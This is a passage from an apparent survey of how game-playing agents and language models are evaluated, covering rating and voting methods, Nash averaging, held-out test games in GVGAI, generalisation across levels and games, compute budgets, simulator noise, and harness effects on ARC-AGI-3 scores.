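Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which A beats C 90 per cent of the time, while B is close to even with both. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo ratings imply that A has only a 63 per cent chance of beating C. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* raises a similar concern about leaderboards that rate language models on users' prompts,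 since redundant data can bias their Elo-based ratings.

### Language models in Game Arena

Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena in August 2025 so that language models could play games against each other. It opened with a chess exhibition. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, eight models played a knockout from 4 to 7 August, with up to four games per match. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won.

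A knockout this short is weak evidence about which model is best. Suppose one model wins 60 per cent of its games against every opponent, no game is drawn, and one extra game settles any 2–2 match. The model has a 68 per cent chance of winning each match, but only a 32 per cent chance of winning all three rounds.

The organisers based the leaderboard on a separate contest in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches for each pair, but a later statement by the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, put the number at 40 or more. On 2 February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Elo ratings in chess. The same two models led in Werewolf, where villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through conversation. The Werewolf leaderboard,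 dated 22 January, uses an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of Elo. Newer models have since appeared. The announcement lists the games separately, with no combined score, and does not specify how to weigh chess against Werewolf.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* estimates several skills instead of a single rating, using about 38,000 matches among 57 models and some human players in 30 text games. It also separates winning a valid game from completing one, because a model can lose through timeouts or repeated illegal moves, which an Elo rating would treat like any other loss.

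### Letting an equilibrium weight the games

A suite can also contain near-copies of a game. The table shows an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, in which the fourth game is a minor variant of the third.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Variant of game 3 | Mean of first three | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
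| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

The variant tests almost nothing new, yet it moves C from last place to first and A from first to last.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which replaces equal weights with weights from an imaginary contest between two players. One player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the expected score, and the other chooses a mix of games to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own mix. An agent's Nash average is its average score under the equilibrium mix of games. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

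With the first three games, the equilibrium gives game 1 about 70 per cent of the weight, game 3 about 30 per cent and game 2 none. A and C tie at 85.06, and B gets 85. When the variant is added, it gets no weight and the result stays the same. An exact copy of game 3 would share game 3's weight. The method handles copies of agents in the same way, so organisers can include every game and agent they have.

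But game 2, where A does best, now has no weight. B, the most even of the three agents, comes last, though by only 0.06. The tie comes from the method, which gives all agents in the equilibrium mix the same average.

In the best-known result, Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 players on 54 Atari games and found a human tied for first with the best programs of the time. They concluded that programs had not yet surpassed human performance, and that the suite contained too many games that suit programs. The tie shows that the programs did worse than the human on some heavily weighted games, but it does not show that the human and the programs were equal on the suite as a whole.

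Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging can concentrate its weights on very few games. With eight agents on 54 Atari games, it used only Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. After they added a human and a random player, it used Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge. The method also requires comparable scores. Without normalisation, all the weight would go to Skiing, where scores are large negative numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the weights depend on which agents take part and that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

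### Games as voters

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each game as a voter that ranks the agents. The method compares scores only within a game, so they don't need a common scale.

GVGAI's ranking points already work this way. They are what voting theorists call a positional scoring rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each place and adds them up. Other such rules include the Borda count, which spaces the points evenly, and plurality voting, which counts only first places. Near-copies of an agent can distort the ranking under any of these rules, so what happened when SampleMCTS left the 2014 table reflects a weakness they all share.

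Scoring rules can also pass over an agent that beats every other. Suppose four games rank three agents in the order C, A, B, and three games rank them A, B, C. On the Formula 1 scale:

A: 4 × 18 + 3 × 25 = 147

C: 4 × 25 + 3 × 15 = 145

A wins, although C did better than both A and B in four of the seven games. Voting theorists call C the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival in a majority of the games.

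Several other rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each agent beats by a majority. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are more complicated, but they also resist distortion from adding copies of an agent. The Kemeny-Young method chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the games' rankings, pair by pair. Checking every possible ranking soon becomes impractical, since even eight agents can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Soft Condorcet optimisation, a later method, is much faster. It gives each agent a numerical rating and adjusts the ratings to minimise a smooth approximation of the same disagreement.

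In practice, the choice of rule may matter little for most agents. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine rules to eight learning agents on 54 Atari games. Rainbow came first under every rule, and only A3C changed its place relative to the others. A3C came second under plurality voting, fourth under most rules, and fifth under Borda and Copeland. It came first in many games but did less well in others, so its place depends on how much a rule rewards first places.

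They also tested whether the rules could predict new results, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. Copeland's rule predicted the order of finish better than Elo did, while Borda did worse. Whether voting works better than rating therefore depends on the voting rule.

Like ranking points, the other voting rules don't take into account the size of each difference. They also don't correct for near-copies of games. In the example with the variant of game 3, A beats C by two games to one before the variant is added, and adding it ties them at two games each. Lanctot and colleagues accept this effect of near-copies because they want evaluators to be able to give important games more weight.

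### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, shows that no voting rule of this kind can avoid every problem. It concerns rules that take any possible set of rankings of three or more agents, by two or more games, and always return a single ranking, with ties allowed. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every game ranks A above B, the final ranking does too.
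- The final order of A and B depends only on how each game orders those two.
- No single game dictates the result, in the sense that whenever it ranks one agent above another, the final ranking must do the same.

The difficulty arises because deciding each pair of agents by majority can produce a cycle. Suppose three games rank the agents A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no ranking. Letting other agents' places influence the order of A and B, as ranking points do, avoids the cycle but breaks the second condition. Arrow proved that no other rule avoids the problem.

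Lanctot and colleagues describe another conflict, between two properties organisers might want in a rule. One is that it always picks the Condorcet winner, and the other is that an agent that wins on two separate sets of games also wins when the sets are combined. No rule can guarantee both without an element of chance. Maximal lotteries guarantee both by giving each agent a probability of being chosen. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, and in the cycle above each agent gets one-third. Lanctot and colleagues favour this method, but a contest that needs a single champion would then have to pick one at random. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries in a more general form, with other payoffs in place of majorities.

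Arrow's theorem does not apply to measures that use more than rankings. In single-player games, the order of two agents by average win rate depends only on their own results, so it can't change when a third agent withdraws. But averaging win rates assumes that a gain of ten percentage points is worth the same in every game.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Contest organisers need to set a rule in advance that entrants cannot easily exploit. If teams may enter several similar agents, ranked pairs or the Schulze method would be safer than Formula 1 points. Points are easier for entrants to check by hand, which may be reason enough to keep them when few agents are alike.

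A measure for tracking progress over several years should not change merely because the set of competing agents has changed. Points and Elo ratings depend on which other agents take part, so they are unsuitable. Average win rates on a fixed suite and normalised scores with fixed human and random baselines are both suitable. Win rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so one game cannot dominate their mean. Normalised scores can exceed 100 per cent, so the interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval summarises them better.

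Finding an agent's weaknesses requires results for individual games, or at least their whole distribution. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible level. The curves for the invented agents X and Y cross because Y scores above 0.5 on all eight games and X on only five, but X scores above 1 on three games and Y on none. Agarwal and colleagues also found crossing curves on Atari, where an agent called IQN did better than Rainbow at levels above twice the human score and worse below that.

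## Does success on known games carry over to unseen ones?

Any measure the organisers choose describes results on the games the agents played. The organisers can find out whether those results carry over to other games only by testing the agents on hidden ones.

### Training, validation and test games

The 2014 contest had training, validation and test sets of games. Perez and colleagues published only the training set in advance, so developers could read its rules and levels and run their agents on it as often as they liked. The validation set stayed on the competition server. When a developer uploaded an agent, the server ran it on the training and validation games and posted the results online. Developers could see how well their agents did on the validation games without knowing what the games were. They could not try their agents on the test set before the deadline.

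Feedback can mislead developers even when the games stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an agent, and each has a 48 per cent chance of winning any given play. On average a version wins 24 of its 50 validation plays, but the luckiest of the 20 will win about 31. If the developer keeps that version, the validation result overstates its strength. The test result doesn't have this bias, because nobody used it to choose a version.

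A test set loses its value once developers know the games. After the 2014 contest, the organisers published the validation games and planned to use the secret test games as the next validation set, so each new contest needed at least ten new games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the three contests of 2015 each had their own validation and test sets. Results from different contests therefore come from different games, and a winner with a higher win rate than another may be a better agent or may have played easier games.

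### What "unseen" can mean

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The play | The rules and the level | Aliens again on the same level, with bombs falling at other times |
| The level | The rules | The secret levels of the 2018 learning track |
| The game | The language and many of its building blocks | The 2014 test set |
| The kind of game | Sometimes only the way the agent receives information and acts | A GVGAI agent playing a board game |

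Success in one row of the table is weak evidence of success in the rows below it. As Luo and colleagues point out, a test on new levels supports a claim about robustness within fixed rules. The 2014 contest went further by using new games, though developers could already have seen the features of those games elsewhere.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tests whether a model can use a game's rules to produce a small neural agent that plays the game. The main results come from 20 private games, with about half of each game's levels held out. The model has not seen these games before, but it is given their rules, so the test concerns new levels and layouts within each game. The paper reports results on 25 public games separately because the model may already know them.

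### What the 2014 results show

The table compares win rates on the three sets. The last two rows pool the plays of the 14 entries and of the organisers' four sample agents.

| Agent | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| adrienctx | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 256 of 500 (51%) |
| JinJerry | 33 of 50 (66%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 216 of 500 (43%) |
| SampleMCTS | 27 of 50 (54%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 158 of 500 (32%) |
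| All entries | 37% | 18% | 23% |
| All sample agents | 30% | 14% | 18% |

Most of the fall in win rates from the training set to the test set could be due to harder games rather than tuning to the known ones. Adrienctx's win rate fell by 29 percentage points. SampleMCTS, a plain search algorithm that judges unfinished plays by the current score, fell by 22 points even though it had no special knowledge of the training games. The entries and the sample agents both kept a little over 60 per cent of their training win rates.

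JinJerry is a good test of this explanation because its developer tuned it on the training games, raising the weight of each part of its scoring formula to see whether the change helped. Its win rate fell by 23 points, almost the same drop as SampleMCTS's. Adrienctx's win rate fell by about six points more than SampleMCTS's, but that difference has a standard error of about 9.5 points from luck in the plays alone. These results don't show an effect of tuning, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

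Difficulty also depends on the agent. The random agent won 10 per cent of its plays on the training set and 16 per cent on the test set, so the test games were not harder for an agent that ignores what is happening. LCU 14 is more likely to have suffered from tuning to the training games, because its hand-written rules included knowledge of particular ones. It dropped from tenth place to last, and its share of plays won fell from 26 to 11 per cent, though its training result rests on only 13 wins.

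Adrienctx, JinJerry and SampleMCTS ranked first, second and third on all three sets. The order below them changed a lot. Culim was sixteenth on the training set, seventh on the validation set and sixth on the test set, while levis501 went from thirteenth to sixth to seventeenth. Among the 15 agents below the top three, the rank correlation with the test order is 0.35 for the training set and 0.19 for the validation set. With so few agents, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

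One reason is that each agent played each training and validation level only once. Adrienctx's ten-win lead over JinJerry on the validation set is about twice its standard error, but most of the other agents were within a few wins of each other. The validation ranking could identify an outstanding agent, but it was almost no use for predicting where an agent in the middle of the table would finish.

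Similarity between games also mattered. IdealStandard came first in Camel Race on the validation set and also won the test game that resembles it. Adrienctx earned no points in Camel Race. Its developer attributes this to the long delay between a good move and its reward, since the agent can't detect rewards beyond the reach of its search tree.

### Learning from a few levels

Without a forward model, a learning agent depends much more than a planning agent on what it learned beforehand.

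In the 2017 learning track, the agents that did best on the training set did not do best on the test set. Liu's *Learning in GVGAI* lists six agents' ranking points on each set. The winner, kkunan, had come last on the training set, and the training-set leader came fifth in the final ranking. An agent that acted at random was second on both sets. With only five minutes of practice per game, the agents had probably learned too little for either ranking to mean much.

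In 2018 the organisers also ran some standard learning algorithms for comparison. The first game was a version of Aliens in which the ship can move and shoot in four directions. The table gives average scores on its three secret levels.

| Agent | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Prioritized dueling deep Q-network | 36.8 | −1 | −2 |
| A2C | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
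| Random actions | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

On level 3, the deep Q-network beat OLETS, which had a forward model and scored 41.7, but on level 4 the network did worse than random play. Liu explains that level 3 closely resembles the second training level. The network could play only that level, so its mean of about 20 over the three levels gives a false impression of moderate success on unseen levels.

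None of the learning agents scored on the second game, a puzzle called Lights On. The levels in the third game had different screen sizes, which the standard algorithms could not handle.

Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, examined learning from one or two levels more systematically. They trained three versions of A2C, a method in which one part of a network chooses actions and another estimates how well the game is going. They trained each version on each set of levels for 50 million frames, with three separate runs, and tested every trained agent 20 times on each of the game's five levels. The table gives the basic version's percentage win rates, with levels numbered from 0.

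| Game | Training levels | All five levels | Training levels only | Unseen levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 0 and 1 | 44 | 97 | 8 |
| Missile Command | 0 and 1 | 60 | 100 | 34 |
| Zelda | 0 and 4 | 30 | 75 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0 and 1 | 53 | 85 | 32 |
| Seaquest | 0 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average over all five levels is misleading because it includes the levels used for training. For Missile Command, even the average over the unseen levels is misleading, because the last level has more cities than missiles and the player cannot lose it. On the other two unseen levels, the agent won about 1 per cent of its plays.

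Balla and colleagues blame this failure on the lack of chance in Missile Command, which lets an agent memorise one successful path. Their evidence that chance helps is thin, since they compared only four games, which differ in many other ways. The agent also failed on most unseen plays of Aliens, which does involve chance.

The Seaquest results better support their other conclusion, that the choice of training levels matters. The player steers a submarine and earns 1,000 points for bringing up four divers at once. Divers appear five times as often on level 3 as on the other levels, so an agent can discover there that rescuing them raises its score. With level 3 in the training set, the average score on the unseen level 4 rose from 411 to 5,333, and the agent won every play. But the researchers left out one of the three training runs because it failed, so the perfect win rate covers only the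 other two.

### Training on thousands of levels

A program that generates levels can give an agent far more variety. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) began by confirming that agents trained on only a few levels do poorly on others. In Zelda, agents trained on the first human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.91 out of 8.

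They then wrote level generators for four GVGAI games and gave the agent a new level each time it played. In one version, the difficulty started at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

In Frogs, agents trained this way won 57 per cent of their plays on unseen levels at the highest difficulty, while agents trained only at that difficulty never won. Neither group won any plays on the five human-designed levels. The agents had learned to handle the generator's levels, and the human-designed ones were too different.

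Solarfox gave the opposite result. An agent trained on difficult generated levels earned 63 per cent of the maximum score on unseen levels of that kind, and between 45 and 76 per cent on human-designed ones. These scores come from a single training run, but they suggest that learning can carry over when the generated levels are similar enough to the test levels.

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) measured how the number of training levels affects success on unseen levels of Super Mario Bros. They trained agents without a forward model on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned rewards for progress and for winning. The collector agent also earned rewards for coins and power-ups, and the killer agent for defeating enemies. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that each agent won.

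| Training levels | Runner | Collector | Killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 22.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 85.5 | 68.0 |

Training on more levels helped a great deal up to 10,000, but beyond that the runner barely improved and the killer got worse. Total training time was the same for every agent, so one with 50,000 levels played each level less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer may need more practice because its style is riskier.

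Each agent had ten tries at a level and needed only one win, so these percentages can overstate how often it would win a single try. The runner's 64.8 per cent could mean that it won anywhere from about 10 per cent of single tries, if every level were equally hard for it, to 64.8 per cent, if it always won some levels and always lost the others. The training and test levels also came from the same generator, so the results don't show whether these agents would repeat the failure in Frogs on levels made by people.

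### From new levels to new games

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents on several steps of transfer. These language-model agents improve by rewriting their own notes, instructions or code, while the underlying model stays fixed. Agents using each of three such methods practised on six games, giving 18 combinations of method and game. The study compared each agent's scores before and after practice.

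| Test after practice | Combinations that improved, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 |
| A different game that tests the same main ability | 9 |

The count treats any improvement, however small, as a success, and two of the games had only five fixed tasks each. Even so, practice helped less reliably when the game changed. The direction of transfer also mattered. Practice on the game Combat raised one method's score on Farm from 1.048 to 1.191, but practice on Farm left the method's score on Combat unchanged at about 0.6.

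Xu and colleagues also tested that method, HyperAgents, on games that mainly test a different ability, and it improved in five of eight pairings. Similarity between games, at least as the researchers classified them, therefore does not reliably predict where practice will help.

Agents that learn from images can also show some transfer to new games. *Odysseus* (2026) trained an agent on five levels of Super Mario Land, then tested it on 50 situations from five other levels and on all 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agent improved on both tests, but both games are Mario platformers, so the result gives little information about transfer to puzzle or racing games.

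*NitroGen* (2026) used far more varied data, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its model's success rate was up to 52 per cent higher than that of models trained from scratch. This is a relative figure for the best case, so it could mean a rise from 10 to about 15 per cent or from 50 to 76 per cent. An agent could gain a large relative advantage from earlier training and still play a new game badly.

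### Learning over repeated attempts

An agent can do well on an unseen game by reasoning from what it observes during a single play, or by learning from earlier plays of that game. A final win rate combines these two sources of success, but *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) separates them for people and language-model agents.

Suppose two agents each play a new game five times. One scores 60 every time, and the other scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Their final and best scores are equal, but only the second agent improved. Its learning curve, which plots score against attempt, rises by ten points per attempt, while the first agent's is flat.

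In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for language-model agents on 20 new text games. The games have hidden and often odd rules, so agents cannot rely on what they already know. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. Agents played 15 games five times and the five hardest games ten times, and repeated the whole series three times without memory of the earlier series. The five hardest games make up half the total score.

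The researchers put scores on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated result. In the table, "best" is the average of the highest scores from each of the three series, and "mean" is the average score over all attempts. "Gain" is the average score on the last two attempts minus the average on the first two, with three attempts at each end for the longer series. "Slope" is the rise per attempt of a straight line fitted to the curve.

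| Player | Best | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Top human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores of the 11 models, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. An agent that starts with low scores has more room to improve, so a steeper curve does not by itself make it the better learner. The slope would be zero for an agent that scored 100 on every attempt or 0 on every attempt.

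Li and colleagues stress that the top human players outscored every agent. But they chose the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, so the top human score of 84.3 may combine the results of up to 20 people. Choosing the best of so many also favours lucky players, whereas the agents' scores are averages over three series. The average student had a lower best score than ten of the 11 models.

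The best score is a poor measure of learning. With no memory of its earlier attempts, Claude Opus 5 reached a best score of 53.4 because it had several tries, but its gain was −5.1. When it could read the full record of those attempts, its best score was only 7.5 points higher, while its gain rose to 11.4.

Even a rising curve may come from memorising what worked in one situation. Half of the games therefore changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the same rules. Li and colleagues compared seven models on these games with and without the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope when the situation repeated, at 4.90, but only the sixth steepest when it changed, at 2.23. Claude Opus 5's slope fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from last place to first, although its figures cover nine games instead of ten. With three series per game, small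 differences in slope could be luck, but Sonnet's slope fell by more than half.

Records of the game Poisoner show how this can happen. The player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes are hidden, and the menu changes between attempts. In one series, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness made no difference to him, and then tested temperature and salt.

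## How much do the conditions of play change the result?

The same agent can get very different results on the same games when researchers change its thinking time, the reliability of its simulator or the software around it. Some of these changes affect results far more than others.

### More time to think

Sample MCTS came third in the first GVGAI contest, which made Nelson wonder whether the games were hard only because agents had just 40 milliseconds per action. He tested the agent with budgets of 1 to 1,024 iterations per action, where an iteration is one simulated continuation of the game. It completed about 30 iterations in 40 milliseconds, so the largest budget was roughly 30 times the contest's.

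At about the contest's budget, the agent won around 22 per cent of its plays. The win rate reached 26 per cent at roughly ten times that budget and then stopped rising. The way the agent lost changed much more. Nelson ended each play after 1,000 steps, and in most of the games running out of time is a loss. With the larger budgets, only 22 per cent of plays ended in an outright loss, such as a collision with an enemy, and the remaining 52 per cent were losses at the time limit.

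Whether surviving until time runs out counts as progress depends on the game. One of Nelson's reviewers remarked that staying alive in Pac-Man is an achievement even if some dots remain, but that lasting until the timeout in Sokoban after getting the boxes stuck is not. Nelson recommends reporting timeouts separately. Counting survival as progress also affects contest rankings, because GVGAI's later tie-break favours agents that last longer before losing. Extra computing time could therefore raise an agent's ranking without helping it win any more plays.

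The plateau probably reflects the agent's design. Sample MCTS looks only ten moves ahead, so with more iterations it searches those ten moves more thoroughly but still can't find a reward on the fifteenth. Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing*, changed the algorithm instead. They combined eight changes to tree search and raised its average win rate over 60 games from 31.0 to 48.4 per cent. That gain of 17 points is far larger than Nelson's gain of four, although the set-ups differed, since their unmodified agent already won more often than his.

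### Counting simulations instead of milliseconds

Nelson counted iterations because he rented cloud computers, which vary in speed. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) similarly counts calls to the forward model, because real time also depends on how efficient the program is and on side effects such as saving data.

The same time limit can allow different amounts of search. Gaina and colleagues reported 480 forward-model calls for sample MCTS, which is about 48 iterations at ten calls each, while Nelson's figure was 30 iterations for the same agent under the same nominal limit. The two studies used different games and computers.

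Counting calls also has a drawback, because it ignores any work an agent does between them. In a contest with a limit of 40 milliseconds, an agent that spends 30 of them finding paths across the map has little time left for simulation. With a fixed number of calls, path-finding doesn't reduce how much the agent can simulate. A fixed number of calls therefore tests how well agents use their simulations, while a time limit tests whole programs on a particular machine.

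### When the simulator or the score misleads

GVGAI agents rely on a simulator that matches the game and a score that shows progress. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, altered both to see whether the ranking would survive. They tested OLETS, the winners of the three 2015 contests (YOLOBOT, Return42 and YBCRIBER) and two sample agents. One sample agent, OLMCTS, is a tree search that simulates every continuation afresh from the current state. The other, RHGA, evolves sequences of seven actions. Each agent played Aliens, Butterflies, Sheriff and Seaquest 500 times under normal conditions and again under each of five changes:

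- **Action cost:** every action costs one point.
- **Discount:** the simulator multiplies the score by 0.9 for each step it looks ahead.
- **Noise in both:** the game and the simulator each have a 25 per cent chance of replacing the agent's action with a random one.
- **Noise in game:** only the real game does this.
- **Noise in simulator:** only the simulator does this.

The table shows each agent's place by ranking points, with its average win percentage in brackets.

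| Agent | Normal | Action cost | Discount | Noise in both | Noise in game | Noise in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 1 (89) | 2 (89) | 1 (81) | 6 (50) | 4 (40) | 2 (64) |
| YBCRIBER | 2 (89) | 1 (95) | 6 (56) | 3 (49) | 2 (47) | 3 (77) |
| Return42 | 3 (82) | 5 (71) | 5 (56) | 2 (51) | 5 (34) | 6 (38) |
| YOLOBOT | 4= (73) | 3 (73) | 4 (64) | 5 (54) | 3 (50) | 4 (64) |
| OLMCTS | 4= (82) | 4 (83) | 2 (87) | 1 (75) | 1 (69) | 1 (83) |
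| RHGA | 6 (78) | 6 (80) | 3 (81) | 4 (54) | 6 (42) | 5 (57) |

The action cost did little harm except to Return42. The discount did more, and the researchers were surprised by how much it disrupted the ranking. YBCRIBER's win rate fell the most, possibly because the formula shrinks the whole score and not just new points. Suppose an agent has 50 points. A state one step ahead with no gain looks worth 45, while a state ten steps ahead with five more points looks worth only about 19. An agent that compares states at different depths will prefer the first. This can affect YBCRIBER because it varies how far it looks ahead. OLMCTS and RHGA normally look a fixed number of moves ahead, so the discount shrinks their options equally, and both won slightly more often than before.

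Noise changed the ranking most. OLMCTS came first whenever there was noise, and OLETS fell from first to last when both the game and the simulator were noisy. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues credit the simple way OLMCTS values a state, by score and result alone, but RHGA values states the same way and lost much more. It seems more likely that OLMCTS benefits from averaging many simulations of each action, which evens out the random moves.

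All six agents did worse when only the game was noisy than when both the game and the agent's simulator were. An agent whose simulator has no noise may plan a route right beside an enemy, and a random move in the game can then kill it. When only the simulator was noisy, OLMCTS won as often as usual.

Pérez-Liébana and colleagues conclude that the GVGAI contest is fairly robust, noting that OLMCTS always beats RHGA. This is weak evidence, because the other 14 pairs of agents all change order by points at least once, though some of the reversals are by only a point or two. The four games are also a narrow sample. All involve chance and award points in small steps, and the researchers chose them partly because good agents win them often. Puzzles and other deterministic games, where one random push can ruin a level, might reorder the agents differently.

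### Stopping the clock

A language model may need several seconds to choose a move, and a character in an arcade game may die in that time. Some suites, such as AI GameStore, therefore pause the game until the model responds. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris, Minesweeper and a copy of Minecraft. Its software takes a screenshot, pauses the game until the model responds, carries out one action and repeats the cycle up to 100 times.

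GameWorld tested 13 models in 18 configurations. Some models used a keyboard and mouse, others chose from named actions such as "jump", and five were tested both ways. Luo and colleagues point out that named actions give an agent a different kind of support from raw controls, but in GameWorld the choice changed the overall progress of those five models by less than two percentage points.

Each task has a target, such as a certain score. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the target, and progress is how far it got:

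progress = (best score − starting score) / (target − starting score)

The software restarts the game after a fatal mistake but keeps the best score so far. If an agent has to collect ten coins and gets six before dying, then two after the restart, its progress is 60 per cent.

| Player | Tasks completed (%) | Average progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Novice human | 55.3 | 64.1 |
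| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 21.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.4 | 30.6 |

The best model made 65 per cent as much progress as the novice but completed only 38 per cent as many tasks. Reporting only progress would make the models look much closer to people. Each human row shows the results of a single postgraduate student, so it is only a rough guide. Stronger models have appeared since.

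Ouyang and colleagues also ran four configurations, all using Qwen models, without pausing the game. All four scored higher than in the paused test. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, using a keyboard and mouse, completed 17.1 per cent of the tasks, up from 14.1 per cent. Over ten repeats of the paused test, that configuration averaged 13.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

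These results do not show that the models play better under time pressure, because the unpaused version allowed much more game time. In the paused version, an action usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds, so 100 actions take 20 to 50 seconds of game time. In the unpaused version, the model took 6.2 seconds per action, so 100 actions took more than ten minutes. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results for this reason. Measuring how much slow thinking hurts performance would require the same amount of game time in both versions.

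### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

A harness is the software around a language model that feeds it the game state, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a suite of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *Schema* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The suite has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for the foundation's own tests and 55 private games for its competition.

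The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an agent 100. The agent scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the full formula. If h is the human number of actions and a is the agent's, a completed level scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. The game score is an average of the level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels.

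Suppose a game has three levels. An agent matches the human baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25 per cent. However few actions it took on the first two levels, it could not score more than 3/6, or 50 per cent, without finishing the third. An agent that completes all three levels with twice the human number of actions also scores 25 per cent, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether an agent was slow or got stuck.

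The human baseline comes from tests with about 500 members of the public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it is the median among players who completed the level. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline describes a typical successful player. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that thinking isn't penalized, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

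### One model, two harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to its models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, and according to The Decoder the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the reasoning and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

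ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses each company's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
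|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
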